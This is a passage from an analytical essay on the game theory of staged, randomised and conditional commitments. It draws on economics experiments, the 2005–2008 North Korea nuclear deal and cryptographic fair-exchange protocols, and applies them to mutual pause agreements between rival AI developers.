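Joint projects have a similar structure, since nobody can recover work already put into them. Lockwood and Thomas describe two earlier models of such projects, by Anat Admati and Motty Perry (1991) and by Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews (1998), in which the partners also contribute gradually. Marx and Matthews allowed any number of partners, who may also get a bonus when the project is complete. Their results hold even if the partners see only the total contributed so far. With two partners, each can work out the other's contribution by subtracting its own from the total. With more than two, the partners can tell that somebody fell short, and can stop contributing in response, but they can't tell who it was.

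Instalments can also protect a party that has to invest before the other pays. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, consider a seller that must invest on behalf of a buyer who could exploit it once it had spent the money. If the seller had to invest everything at once, it would expect this and invest nothing. Some investment becomes possible if the seller invests in smaller steps, because the buyer has a reason not to exploit it while it still wants the rest.

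### Starting small when the other party may be a cheat

The seven-step schedule starts with its largest step. Under it, a party would gain exactly as much as it lost by skipping a step, provided that each party is certain the other will perform. If A thinks B may be a cheat who will skip the first step, A expects less from the later steps, but it would still gain just as much by skipping its own first step. Even a slight doubt therefore calls for a smaller first step, and people who don't trust each other do usually start with a small one.

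Suppose the parties start with 5 per cent. A would save 0.1 by skipping this step, and the later steps are worth about 0.73 to it if B is honest, so A should perform even if it believes B is 86 per cent likely to cheat. If both perform, the steps can grow by a third each month until the fifth, which is 16 per cent, and must then shrink. Reaching 90 per cent takes ten steps instead of seven.

Starting small also tends to expose impatient cheats early. To cheat on the second step instead of the first, B has to perform the first, losing 2 for each unit of that step. Cheating a month later on the second step, which is a third larger, gains it 4 for each of those units, so waiting is worthwhile only if B's discount factor is above a half. A less patient B cheats on the first step, when A has only 0.1 at stake. But a patient cheat can pass the early tests. If B had the same discount factor as A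 but actually lost 2.8 per unit by performing, rather than 2, it would complete four steps and skip the fifth, which is the largest.

Joel Watson developed the general theory of partnerships that start small. In his models, neither partner knows whether the other is trustworthy, and they choose the stakes together but decide separately whether to cooperate or betray. His *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) considers the best equilibria when partners can commit to how the stakes will change over time. In these equilibria, the stakes generally grow, partners' behavior quickly reveals whether they are trustworthy, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they initially were about each other.

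The problem is harder when partners can revise their plans, because both may want to move straight to large steps after a small one succeeds. A cheat that expects this has a reason to wait. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, imposed a strong condition on which plans would survive such revisions and found that it selected a single equilibrium, in which the partners start small. Cheats and cooperative partners take longer to tell apart in this equilibrium than when the partners can commit to a plan. Rivals may therefore have to resist speeding up the schedule when early steps go well.

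Much of the evidence that people start small comes from trade, where a buyer can place a trial order and look for another supplier if it goes badly. In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, Rauch and Watson (1999) link the tendency to start small to the risk of the project, the cost of finding a new partner, and how well the parties can monitor each other. Two rival powers cannot replace each other, so a failed test gives them a reason to stop but no way to find a better partner.

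### The last step

A schedule with a known last step can unravel from the end. Each party saves something by skipping the last step and loses nothing, because no steps remain. Both know this, so neither has a reason to perform the step before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. Ten equal monthly steps would fail even if both parties could be sure of the last two, because skipping the eighth saves 0.2 and the two remaining steps are worth only 0.185.

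Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) point out in *Building trust* that a known end is especially bad for a gradual build-up, because the value of the remaining relationship falls every period while the stakes are supposed to rise. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2004) with a fixed number of periods, successful employers and workers started with high wages and high effort instead of building up gradually. Some cooperation can survive a known end if each party thinks the other may be someone who always returns good conduct. Each then has a reason to behave well for a while so that the other keeps believing this.

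The schedule in the running example avoids the problem by never ending. After 20 steps, less than a tenth of one per cent remains, but each party still has something to lose by cheating. In practice a party can't scrap a thousandth of a warship, so the steps have to end. The parties could leave the end date open, or have it hidden from both of them, but the simplest remedy is to make the last step so small that cheating on it isn't worth the trouble. A finite schedule of shrinking steps can then work if parties ignore gains below some small amount, as most people probably do. If they don't, even a small gain from cheating on the last step gives them a reason to cheat on the step before it, and so on back to the first.

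The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm worked on this problem in the 1990s for software agents that trade without a court to enforce their contracts. He looked for ways to divide goods and payments into portions so that neither agent would ever do better by leaving with what it had. If a defector loses only the rest of the exchange, whoever owes the last delivery is always tempted to withhold it. But if a defector also loses something else, such as its reputation with other traders, the agents can complete the exchange as long as the gain from defecting stays below that loss at every step. If the goods can't be divided finely enough, there may be no safe sequence.

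That extra loss can be very small. Suppose a party loses a fixed amount H, in addition to all later steps, whenever it skips a step, and every skipped step is discovered. With no division into steps, H must be at least 2 to deter cheating, which is what the party would save by skipping the whole obligation. With five steps, an H of 0.2 is enough, with 10 per cent of the work left for the last step. With eleven steps, an H of 0.02 is enough, because the last step is only 1 per cent of the work and skipping it would save exactly 0.02. Earlier steps can be larger because a party that skips one also loses the later ones. A party that cares even slightly about its reputation could therefore complete a schedule like this, which has a definite end.

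### Deposits and hostages

The parties can create this cost themselves by putting up deposits. If a cheater loses a deposit H with probability q, the deposit deters cheating when qH is at least the gain from cheating. If the whole obligation is carried out in a single step, H must be at least 2 if cheating is always detected, 4 if it is detected half the time, and 20 if it is detected one time in ten. Parties with poor monitoring would therefore need deposits many times larger than the obligation, unless they also divided it into steps. False alarms also make large deposits risky for honest parties. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, an honest party that had deposited 4 would expect to lose 0.08 at every check.

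Somebody also has to decide when a party forfeits its deposit. A neutral bank holding the money would want proof of a breach, which the injured party may be unable to give. A rival holding the money can act on its own intelligence, but it can also invent a breach. In the running example, each party gains only 1 from the whole exchange, so a rival holding a deposit of 4 would gain more by falsely accusing the other party and keeping the money.

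The economist Oliver Williamson examined this danger in a 1983 article on using hostages to support exchange. The best hostage is valuable to the party that gives it but worth little to the one that holds it, so the holder has little to gain by seizing it without cause. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally does better to send the less beautiful one. Money is a poor hostage by this standard, and a machine built for one customer is a better one, because its owner loses most of its value if the relationship ends but nobody else wants it.

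Schelling remarked that people exchanged hostages in an earlier age, and he described some modern equivalents. Rival firms might exchange shares, so that each would suffer if it ruined the other. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use might have to make it useless. They would not need anyone to judge compliance afterwards, because they would do all the work at the start and could see the result.

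Another possibility is to let either party destroy both deposits at any time without giving a reason. An accuser then loses its own deposit whether or not the accusation is true, which should discourage false accusations but also makes honest ones harder to make. A party already harmed by a breach would have to give up its deposit to punish the cheater, who might reasonably doubt that it would do so. The system therefore still relies on the injured party's anger, or on its concern for how future partners will treat it.

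### What experiments have found about gradual steps

Gradualism has succeeded most clearly in a game where nobody can profit by cheating. At Renmin University of China in July 2010, 256 subjects, mostly students, played in groups of four. In each period, every member chose whether to pay a set stake into a common pool. If all four paid, each got back double the stake. Otherwise, those who had paid lost their money. Afterwards they learned only whether all four had paid. Some groups faced the highest stake, usually 14 points, from the beginning. Others had a stake of 2 points for six periods, then 14. For the rest, the stake rose by 2 points each period until it reached the highest level.

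| Path of the stakes | Groups in which all four paid in the final period |
| --- | --- |
| High from the start | 16.7% |
| Low, then a sudden jump | 33.3% |
| Gradual increase | 61.1% |

At low stakes, the groups that later jumped to high stakes had succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, as had the gradual groups. In the period of the jump, the success rate of the groups that jumped fell to 33 per cent, often because one or two members of a successful group stopped paying. Over all six high-stakes periods, the difference between the two paths was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), with 18 groups on each path. When the subjects moved to new groups, those from the gradual path were 12 percentage points more likely to pay at first, but the difference soon disappeared.

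In this game, a player who expects everyone else to contribute does best to contribute too. The only problem is that players may doubt the others will contribute, and small steps help to build that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals also have to resist the gain from cheating a partner who keeps its commitment.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, tested gradualism in a game that does include this temptation. Pairs of strangers played a prisoner's dilemma twice, with a fixed total at stake divided between the two stages. Tokens that a player gave to the partner tripled in value. A computer had divided the stakes at random in earlier sessions, and the players chose the split in the new ones. Joint payoffs were highest with roughly a third of the stakes in the first stage and two-thirds in the second, whether the computer or the players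 set the split.

Many subjects discovered this for themselves. In the 20-round sessions, the share who put less than half the stakes in the first stage rose from 36 per cent in the early rounds to 54 per cent in the last ones. In a longer session with 22 subjects, it rose from 45 to 64 per cent. Over the last ten rounds of the 20-round sessions, payoffs were about 10 per cent higher when players set the stakes than when a computer did. They were 19 per cent higher in games with a fairly even split of the stakes, perhaps because choosing such a split signalled an intention to cooperate. Players who made these choices may also have been more cooperative to begin with.

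The results show why a very small first stage isn't the best test. The smaller it is, the less people who plan to cheat later give up by cooperating in it, so cooperation there is weaker evidence of what someone will do next. They also have more to gain by cheating in the larger second stage. With only two stages and a known end, purely selfish players should not have cooperated at all, so the result depends on some people being willing to cooperate if they think their partner will.

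Kartal and colleagues tested whether the option of small steps makes people better off. Their 684 subjects in Vienna and Konstanz played a game in which a sender could trust a receiver, who then chose whether to return the trust or betray it. In the gradual version the sender could choose low, medium or high trust, while the simple version offered only high trust or none. After each round the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing, so players could not know which round would be the last. One receiver in eight was a computer that never betrayed the sender.

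They measured efficiency on a scale from 0, the payoff without any trust, to 1, the payoff from full trust that receivers always returned.

| Setting | Gradual version | Simple version | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.456 | Yes, gradual worse |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 0.266 | 0.314 | No |
| Sender gains less from returned trust | 0.380 | 0.384 | No |
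| As above, and three in eight receivers always betray | 0.130 | 0.012 | Yes, gradual better |

Gradual steps therefore helped only where trusting was very risky. With so many receivers certain to cheat, most senders in the simple version refused to trust anyone, while those in the gradual version could test the receiver first. In the baseline game, enough receivers were trustworthy for senders to risk high trust, and those who started low gave up part of the possible gains while they tested. Within the gradual version, starting low was still the best choice for the individual sender, but much of the resulting loss fell on the receivers.

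This matches the arithmetic above, in which a schedule that starts at 5 per cent is worth 0.78 to honest parties, compared with 0.89 for the seven-step schedule and 1 for immediate exchange. Rivals with good reason to trust each other would lose some of that value by going slowly. There is also evidence against gradualism from a related setting, where Offerman and van der Veen (2013) used subsidies to revive contributions to a public good after cooperation had failed. A sudden large subsidy worked better than a gradual increase.

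In all of these experiments, the parties found out when someone skipped a step. Players in the games run by Andreoni and colleagues and by Kartal and colleagues learned what their partner had done, and those in the Beijing experiment learned at once if anyone had failed to pay. The results offer little evidence about a schedule whose steps the parties can see only some of the time.

### North Korea's "action for action" agreement, 2005–2008

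In September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. It did so in a joint statement with South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and Russia, the other members of the Six-Party Talks. The six countries agreed to proceed "commitment for commitment, action for action", but set no schedule. The talks soon stalled over American measures against a bank in Macau, which had frozen about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

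The parties agreed on specific steps in February 2007. North Korea would shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and readmit international inspectors in return for 50,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It would get up to 950,000 tonnes more, or aid of equal value, as it disabled the facilities and declared all its nuclear programmes. In an agreement that October, the United States promised to move towards removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

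The steps worked fairly well as long as both sides could see them. Inspectors confirmed the shutdown in July 2007, about three months late because the frozen money was slow to reach North Korea. American technicians at Yongbyon watched the disabling work. When fuel aid arrived slowly, North Korea slowed the removal of fuel rods from the reactor. Both the shortfall and the response were small and visible. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

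The declaration was harder to check than the deliveries of fuel oil, because nobody outside North Korea could tell whether it was complete. North Korea handed it over the day before the demolition, almost six months late. The declaration gave figures for plutonium but did not settle American suspicions about uranium enrichment or nuclear help to Syria. The United States wanted a verification system, including the right to take samples, before it removed North Korea from the terrorism list. North Korea replied that verification was not part of the current phase. It stopped disabling Yongbyon in August and began to restore the facilities in September.

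The United States took North Korea off the list in October, after talks in Pyongyang that it believed had produced an understanding on verification. Part of that understanding was only oral, and North Korea soon denied that it had agreed to sampling. The six governments met in December but failed to agree on a written protocol. By then they had delivered well over half of the promised aid, though Japan had refused to contribute because of a dispute over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and tested another device in May. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a uranium-enrichment plant, which it said had 2,000 centrifuges, in a building at Yongbyon once used to make fuel.

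Dividing the bargain into steps limited what each side lost. The other governments lost fuel aid and some diplomatic concessions, and North Korea lost a cooling tower and the use of its reactor for several years. But most of the visible steps came early, while answering the most important question, what North Korea had outside the known facilities, depended on a step the others could not check. With q close to zero, no step would have been small enough. The parties had also not settled whether verification had to come before or after the removal from the list, so each could say the other had to act next.

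Better drafting might not have saved the agreement. North Korea may never have intended to give up its weapons, in which case the early steps let the other parties find that out while giving up fairly little. The Bush administration was also due to leave office in January 2009, so North Korea had reason to wait and see what the next administration would offer.

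## Randomising who moves first and when the exchange ends

By late 2008, North Korea and the United States each thought the other had to act next. A coin toss would settle that sort of dispute. Randomisation can also keep each party from knowing whether it is acting first or second, or which step will be the last.

### Tossing a coin for the first step

Going first is a disadvantage even if both parties are honest, because the first mover gives something up before it gets anything back. If the two developers in the running example take turns for two months at δ = 0.95, the first ends up 0.85 better off and the second 1.1 better off than if both had raced. Deciding the order by coin toss is fair in advance, because each developer has the same chance of going first.

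Tossing a coin to decide who moves first doesn't make the second developer any more likely to keep its promise, so the developer that loses refuses to move first and both race, as they would have without the coin.

Both developers would gain on average if they could bind themselves to obey the coin toss, even if they knew that the winner would cheat. The winner would gain 3 and the loser would lose 2, so each developer's expected gain before the toss would be 0.5. But rivals without a court have nobody to make the loser comply.

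### Hiding each party's place in the order

The second developer cheats because it knows the first has already done its part. *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* (Nishihara, 1997) showed that players may cooperate if they don't know the order in which they move.

Suppose a messenger secretly decides at random whether A or B moves first, then visits each in private, where it must choose to restrain itself or race. The messenger tells a party if its rival has already chosen to race, and otherwise says nothing. A party that hears nothing can't tell whether it is moving first or moving second after a rival that chose restraint. Each party plans to restrain itself if it hears nothing and to race if it hears that its rival chose to race.

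When A hears nothing, racing would save it c. If A is second, racing has no further consequences, because B has already restrained itself. If A is first, the messenger will report the defection, B will race in response, and A will lose the b that B's restraint would have brought. The two cases are equally likely, so A expects to lose b/2 by racing. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if

b ≥ 2c.

B's threat to race is credible because a party that hears of a defection knows it is second. Restraint would then reduce its payoff by c and could not influence anyone.

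The running example fails this test because cheating saves 2 and the expected loss from it is only 1.5. If b were 5, the expected loss would be 2.5, and both parties could restrain themselves even if they never dealt with each other again.

If the messenger notices a defection only with probability q, the condition becomes qb ≥ 2c. With b = 5, q must be at least 0.8. In the running example, a q of about 0.105 was enough to deter cheating in a long-running bargain, but here b would have to be about 38 for that q to be enough. Detection must be more reliable here because the cheater risks only one month of its rival's restraint, and only if it moves first, rather than all the months to come.

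Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because if A expects B to race whatever happens, A does best to race too. Nishihara (2008) proved in *非協力探知型情報構造によるN人囚人のジレンマの解消* that with any number of players and a simple kind of linear payoff, either everyone cooperates in equilibrium or nobody does. The cooperative equilibrium is fairly robust once players reach it. *Stability of the cooperative equilibrium in N-person prisoners' dilemma with sequential moves* (Nishihara, 1999) shows that it survives agreements among groups of players to defect together, as well as slight mistakes if the payoff condition holds by some margin.

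### Larger groups and clues about the order

Nishihara's messenger has to tell every later player about a defection. Gallice and Monzón (2018), in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*, replaced the messenger with direct observation. Each player sees the choices of the few players just before it, but doesn't know how many others came earlier. Players contribute to a common pool unless they see that someone hasn't.

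In their example, ten players can each contribute 1. The total grows by a factor of 2.5 and all ten share it equally, so every contribution brings each player 0.25. If everyone contributes, each ends up 1.5 ahead. The first player would get nothing by defecting, because all the others would follow, while the last would get 2.25 by defecting after nine contributions. If the players knew their positions, the last would defect, the ninth would then have no reason to contribute, and so on back to the first.

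Now suppose each player sees only the choice of the player just before it. A player that sees a contribution could be anywhere from second to tenth. On average it is sixth, with five contributions already made, so it can expect 1.25 from defecting and 1.5 from contributing. It contributes in order to keep the later players contributing.

Seeing more of the earlier choices makes cooperation harder. A player that sees four contributions knows that it isn't among the first four, so it has fewer players left to influence. Gallice and Monzón show that if n players each see the last m choices, full contribution requires the multiplier to be at least

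2(1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)).

With ten players and a multiplier of 2.5, cooperation is possible if each player sees one, two or three earlier choices, but not if each sees four. If the multiplier is below the threshold for cooperation, nobody contributes. Cooperation also fails if players see no earlier choices, because they cannot influence those who move later.

Gallice and Monzón also apply the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which every player's choice affects all the others. If b = 5, c = 2 and each player sees the last two choices, their condition requires at least eleven players. Two players could be enough if a messenger reported only defections. With only two parties and no messenger, the second sees what the first did and so knows that it is second.

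The parties don't have to be completely ignorant of their positions, but clues weaken the incentive to cooperate. In the two-party case with b = 5, a party that hears nothing will cheat if it is more than 60 per cent sure that it is second. With ten players who each see two earlier choices, the required multiplier rises from 2.22 to 3.64 if each player also gets a signal of its position that is right half the time. A player whose signal indicates that it is last needs the higher multiplier to be willing to cooperate.

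So far, laboratory results give little reason to hide the order. In *Cooperation in a sequential dilemma game*, Vyrastekova and Funaki (2018) tested a game that met Nishihara's conditions. Some subjects didn't know their place in the order and learned only whether somebody had already defected. Others played the same game but knew their place. Theory predicts that cooperation is possible only in the first group, yet the second group cooperated more often.

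*Position uncertainty in a sequential public goods game* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2025) tested the model of Gallice and Monzón. About 25 per cent of subjects behaved as the model predicts. Most were conditional cooperators, willing to contribute if others did, and only a small minority free-rode. Conditional cooperators may cooperate even when they know their position, because they return the cooperation they see. Hiding the order could even reduce their cooperation if it leaves them unsure whether anyone has cooperated yet.

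### Ending at random

If the parties know which step is last, they have an incentive to cheat on that step, and then on the ones before it. They can avoid this by choosing the end at random. Suppose a public draw after each month ends the pact with a fixed probability h. Next month's cooperation then has value only if the pact survives, so parties with discount factor δ behave as if it were δ(1 − h).

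If the parties notice every defection, this adjusted discount factor must be at least c/b, which is two-thirds in the running example. With δ = 0.95, h can then be as high as about 30 per cent, so a pact that lasts little more than three months on average can hold. If they notice only a quarter of defections, h can be at most about 6 per cent, and the pact must last at least fifteen months on average.

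Keeping the end date secret doesn't solve the problem if both sides know the latest it could be. Suppose a third party picks a date and tells both sides only that it falls within the next twelve months. If the pact reaches the twelfth month, both know that it is the last, so both cheat. In the eleventh month, they don't know whether the pact will continue, but they have no future cooperation to protect either way, so they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first. To avoid this, the draw has to leave a good chance of another month however long the pact has lasted.

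A pact with a random end makes cheating more tempting than one with no planned end. With h = 5 per cent, the pact has a 46 per cent chance of ending within a year, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating roughly doubles, from 0.105 to 0.216. A random end is therefore useful mainly when the alternative is a fixed end date.

Experiments disagree on how much a random ending helps cooperation. In 2005, Pedro Dal Bó found that people cooperated more when chance ended the game than when they played a fixed number of rounds with the same expected length. In 2012, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace found no significant difference in average cooperation, although the rule for ending the game may affect how people behave towards the end. People often need experience before they start to reason backwards from a known last round, so a fixed end may reduce cooperation less the first time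 than theory suggests.

### Fair exchange in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. Two parties want to sign a contract over a network, but whoever sends a signature first is bound while the other is still free. One early approach was gradual release, in which each party reveals its secret bit by bit. If one stops, each can work out the rest of the other's secret with a similar amount of computation. But a party with much faster computers would finish sooner, which is a particular weakness if the contract concerns computing power.

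Michael Rabin proposed a different solution in 1983, using a "beacon" that broadcasts random numbers at regular intervals. The parties agree that the contract will bind them if they have both signed a message naming the number that the beacon broadcasts next. They try again with new messages until a number matches. One party has to send its message first, and the other could then stop without sending its own, but with a hundred possible numbers it would have only a 1 per cent chance of holding a binding signature without having given one.

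*A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, 1990) needs no beacon, but it relies on a judge to settle disputes. The parties take turns sending signed offers, each of which would make the contract binding with a stated probability that rises slowly as the exchange continues. If one party stops, the other can take the latest offer it received to the judge, who makes a simple calculation and rules that the contract binds both or neither. Suppose that A holds an offer with a probability of 61.2 per cent and B holds one with a probability of 60 per cent. If the same random number decides both claims, B can enforce the contract in about 98 per cent of the cases in which A can. Unlike gradual release, the protocol works even if one party has far more computing power.

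The judge has nothing to do if both parties are honest, but the parties still need one. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* (1985), the conference version of the article, argues that contract signing cannot be fair without a trusted third party.

In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that even when two parties toss a coin by exchanging messages, one of them can always bias the result by stopping early. Suppose each party keeps a provisional result to use if the other stops replying. Before the first message, these results agree only half the time. By the end they must always agree, so at some point one party learns something about the result before the other does, and can stop if it doesn't like what it has learned. If the exchange takes r rounds, one of the parties can always shift the odds by an amount of the order of 1/r, so more rounds reduce the advantage but never remove it.

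In *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008) showed that two parties can compute some functions of interest with complete fairness, so that neither can learn the answer while denying it to the other. For example, the parties can find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Researchers had, by the paper's account, taken Cleve's proof to rule this out for two decades.

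In one of their protocols, the parties first run a joint computation that picks a decisive round at random and keeps it hidden from both of them. They then exchange messages round by round. Before the decisive round, each gets a fake answer, computed from its own secret input and a random substitute for the other's. From the decisive round onwards, both get the true answer. A party that stops before the decisive round has learned nothing, and after that round the other party has the answer too. Stopping therefore gives a party an advantage only in the decisive round itself, which it can't identify.

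In one of the paper's examples, the answer is 0 or 1, and each round has a one-in-five chance of being the decisive one, provided no earlier round was. Suppose the true answer is 0 and a cheat plans to stop if it sees 0 in the first round. It sees 0 three-fifths of the time, but in only a third of those cases is it seeing the true answer. In the rest, it is seeing a fake that happens to match. When the cheat stops, the honest party falls back on an answer computed with a random guess at the cheat's input.

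This method gives complete fairness only for certain functions. In *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, Asharov, Beimel and colleagues (2014) examined which functions with a yes-or-no answer allow it. Dov Gordon and Jonathan Katz showed in 2010 that parties can compute many more functions if they accept partial fairness. The parties choose a number p, and the outcome differs from a perfectly fair one with probability at most about 1/p. A larger p requires more rounds.

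| Method | What it guarantees | Outside help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rabin's beacon | A party that stops early has only a small chance of binding the other alone | A trusted source of random numbers, and a court to enforce the contract |
| Ben-Or and colleagues | If one party can enforce the contract, the other almost certainly can too | A judge, but only in a dispute |
| Gordon and colleagues | Complete fairness, for some functions | None |
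| Gordon and Katz | Unfairness of at most about 1/p, for a wider range of functions | None |

### What carries over to limits on AI

All these methods rely on messages, such as digital signatures, that the recipient can check on arrival. In the protocols of Gordon and colleagues, each message carries a code that exposes tampering, and the recipient treats a message that fails the check as if the sender had quit. A month of restraint produces no message that a rival can check this way. A developer could sign a statement every month that it had not trained a forbidden model, and train one anyway. The rival would receive a valid signature and not know that the exchange had already broken down.

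The protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues could prevent one government from being bound to a pause agreement before the other, but it couldn't make either of them comply, so the agreement would still need enforcement. The judge in the protocol can work out from the messages whether the agreement is binding, but can't tell from them what happened inside a data centre.

A pause also has no single moment at which one party irreversibly gets what it wants from the other. Each developer pauses for one month at a time and can resume racing when it notices a defection. Hiding which round is decisive would matter more if one month of secret work could win the race. Even then, the developer doing that work would be the first to know it had succeeded, whereas in the cryptographic protocol neither party knows when the decisive round has occurred.

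Hiding the order of restraint is hardly more practical. A government or company will usually want credit for starting a pause, so it will announce the date. Even if it doesn't, employees and customers may notice the change. Such clues could easily make its rival more than 60 per cent sure of being second. A secret order for two parties would also require a messenger who could observe both and whom both believed. With such a messenger, the rivals could set up ordinary monitoring instead, which would deter cheating even if the chance of detection were much lower.

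In principle, the parties could end the exchange at random by holding a public draw every month. A random end is a poor fit for a pause meant to last until developers reach a safety milestone, because the draw could end the pause long before that. It makes more sense for a temporary limit that would otherwise expire on a fixed date.

Drawing lots is most useful for steps that both sides can see, such as declaring a chip cluster or scrapping chips in front of the other party's observers. In the earlier seven-step schedule, both parties performed each step at the same time. Suppose they instead perform it one after the other within the same month. If the second party cheats, it still avoids the burden of its own step but loses all the later ones, so the steps can shrink at the same rate as before. The first party has less reason to cheat than before, because if it skips its step, it also loses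 the other party's step that month.

Unlike in the one-off exchange, the loser of the draw therefore has a good reason to go ahead. It still bears all the exposure for that step, which is 0.6 for the first and largest, while the second party can wait to see the step completed before it acts. A fresh draw each month gives both parties the same expected exposure. Alternating would be less fair because the steps shrink, so the party that started would bear about 59 per cent of the total.

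Some evidence suggests that acting in a visible order helps people cooperate. Suetens (2020) compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players chose at the same time with ones in which they chose in turn. Mutual cooperation is possible in equilibrium under the same conditions in both, but players who choose in turn have less need to guess what the other will do. Choosing in turn raised the cooperation rate by about 40 percentage points when incentives to cooperate were intermediate, but made little difference when they were very weak or very strong.

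The draw is easy to arrange. Cleve's limit applies to parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages, and negotiators can avoid it by tossing a physical coin in the same room. They could also agree in advance to use the last digit of a public lottery result, as long as neither side controls the lottery.

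## Making each promise conditional on the other's conduct

If two developers each promise "I will pause if you pause", neither has to go first. But the promises don't settle whether anybody pauses. Both developers keep their word if both pause, and also if neither does, because then neither has met the other's condition.

Some pairs of conditional promises cannot both be kept. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Promises also conflict in a prisoner's dilemma if the first player commits to copying the second, while the second commits to doing the opposite of the first.

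### Thresholds that bind everyone at once

An assurance contract avoids the circularity of promises that depend on each other's fulfillment by making the obligation depend on who has signed, which is settled before anyone has to act. The contract binds all its signatories, but only once enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding sites work this way when they charge backers only if pledges reach a target.

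In the running example, A risks nothing by signing such a contract. If B signs too, A gets 3 a month instead of 2. If B refuses, the contract never takes effect and A gets 2, as it would have anyway. A might still not bother to sign if it expects B to refuse. To remedy this, the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested in 1998 that the organiser pay a small bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails to reach its threshold.

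All this assumes that somebody enforces the contract once it takes effect. After both developers sign, each would still gain 2 a month by racing in secret. A threshold removes doubt about whether the other party will join, but not about whether it will comply. The offers AI companies made in 2026 to slow down if others did so leave the same doubt about compliance.

With more than two parties, the threshold matters. Suppose there are ten developers, and each one's restraint costs it 2 and is worth 0.5 to each of the others. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 2.5. With a threshold of eight, the eight signatories gain 1.5 each, while the two outsiders gain 4 each without giving anything up, so every developer would like to be one of the two. A threshold of ten prevents developers from benefiting as outsiders, but any one developer can then block the agreement.

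Any one of 44 named countries can keep the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, and thirty years later some of them still had not ratified it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed only eleven ratifications, from countries that together used two-thirds of the chemicals, and it took effect in 1989. The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in the chemicals with them.

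### Pledges that can read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) replaces promises with computer programs. Each player submits a program that chooses the player's action in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects. With the running example's payoffs, the player who switched then gets at most 2 instead of 3.

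This works even though the players meet only once and have no future cooperation to lose. Each program compares two existing texts without having to predict what the other will do, so the reasoning isn't circular. Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure for itself.

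Kalai and colleagues extended the idea from programs to any "commitment device", such as an agent with fixed instructions. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only if the other side also hired a flexible lawyer. Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with a tough one, whatever the other chooses. The flexible lawyer responds to the other lawyer's type, not to what that lawyer does, so the outcome is always definite.

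Their theorem also covers outcomes that require a lottery. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the one that fights gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The fair and efficient outcome is to choose at random who gives way, which gives each an average of 5. The players can do this without a neutral party if each submits a random number with its pledge and the two numbers together determine who gives way, since neither player can then bias the result. Nobody has to take part, because every player can still play the original game without a commitment.

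Requiring identical texts is a serious weakness, because two developers that wrote the same pledge in slightly different words would end up racing. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls the arrangement fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had already designed programs that don't need to match, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Each program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Applied to the statement that both programs cooperate, the theorem implies that both find their proofs and cooperate.

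Oesterheld's own program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that choice. Two such programs would simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of the simulated programs cooperates unconditionally. Every program further up the chain then cooperates too. If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain has about twenty links on average. If the probability is too high, a program that always races gains more from the unconditional cooperation than it would by cooperating. In the running example, the probability must be below one-third to prevent this. *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* shows that programs that simulate each other cannot achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they have access to the same random numbers.

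All these results assume that each party can read the other's commitment and that the commitment determines what the other party does. A company's published pledge to pause meets only the first condition, because its executives still decide each month what its data centres do. Kalai and colleagues leave open what commitments can achieve when they are not fully observable, and mention earlier papers that disagreed about it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* deals with the related problem of players who have private information. Each can choose to reveal what it knows only to a player that has made a suitable commitment and also reveals its own information.

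### Matching a rival's cuts

Rivals can also break the circle by doing a little unconditionally and matching the rest. Suppose each developer cuts its computing power by 10 per cent whatever happens, plus 0.8 of the cut it saw the other make the month before. Both cut 10 per cent in the first month, 18 per cent in the second and about 24 per cent in the third. The cuts approach 50 per cent, where 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50, and reach 45 per cent after eleven months. (The arithmetic here and in the rest of this discussion of matching is original.)

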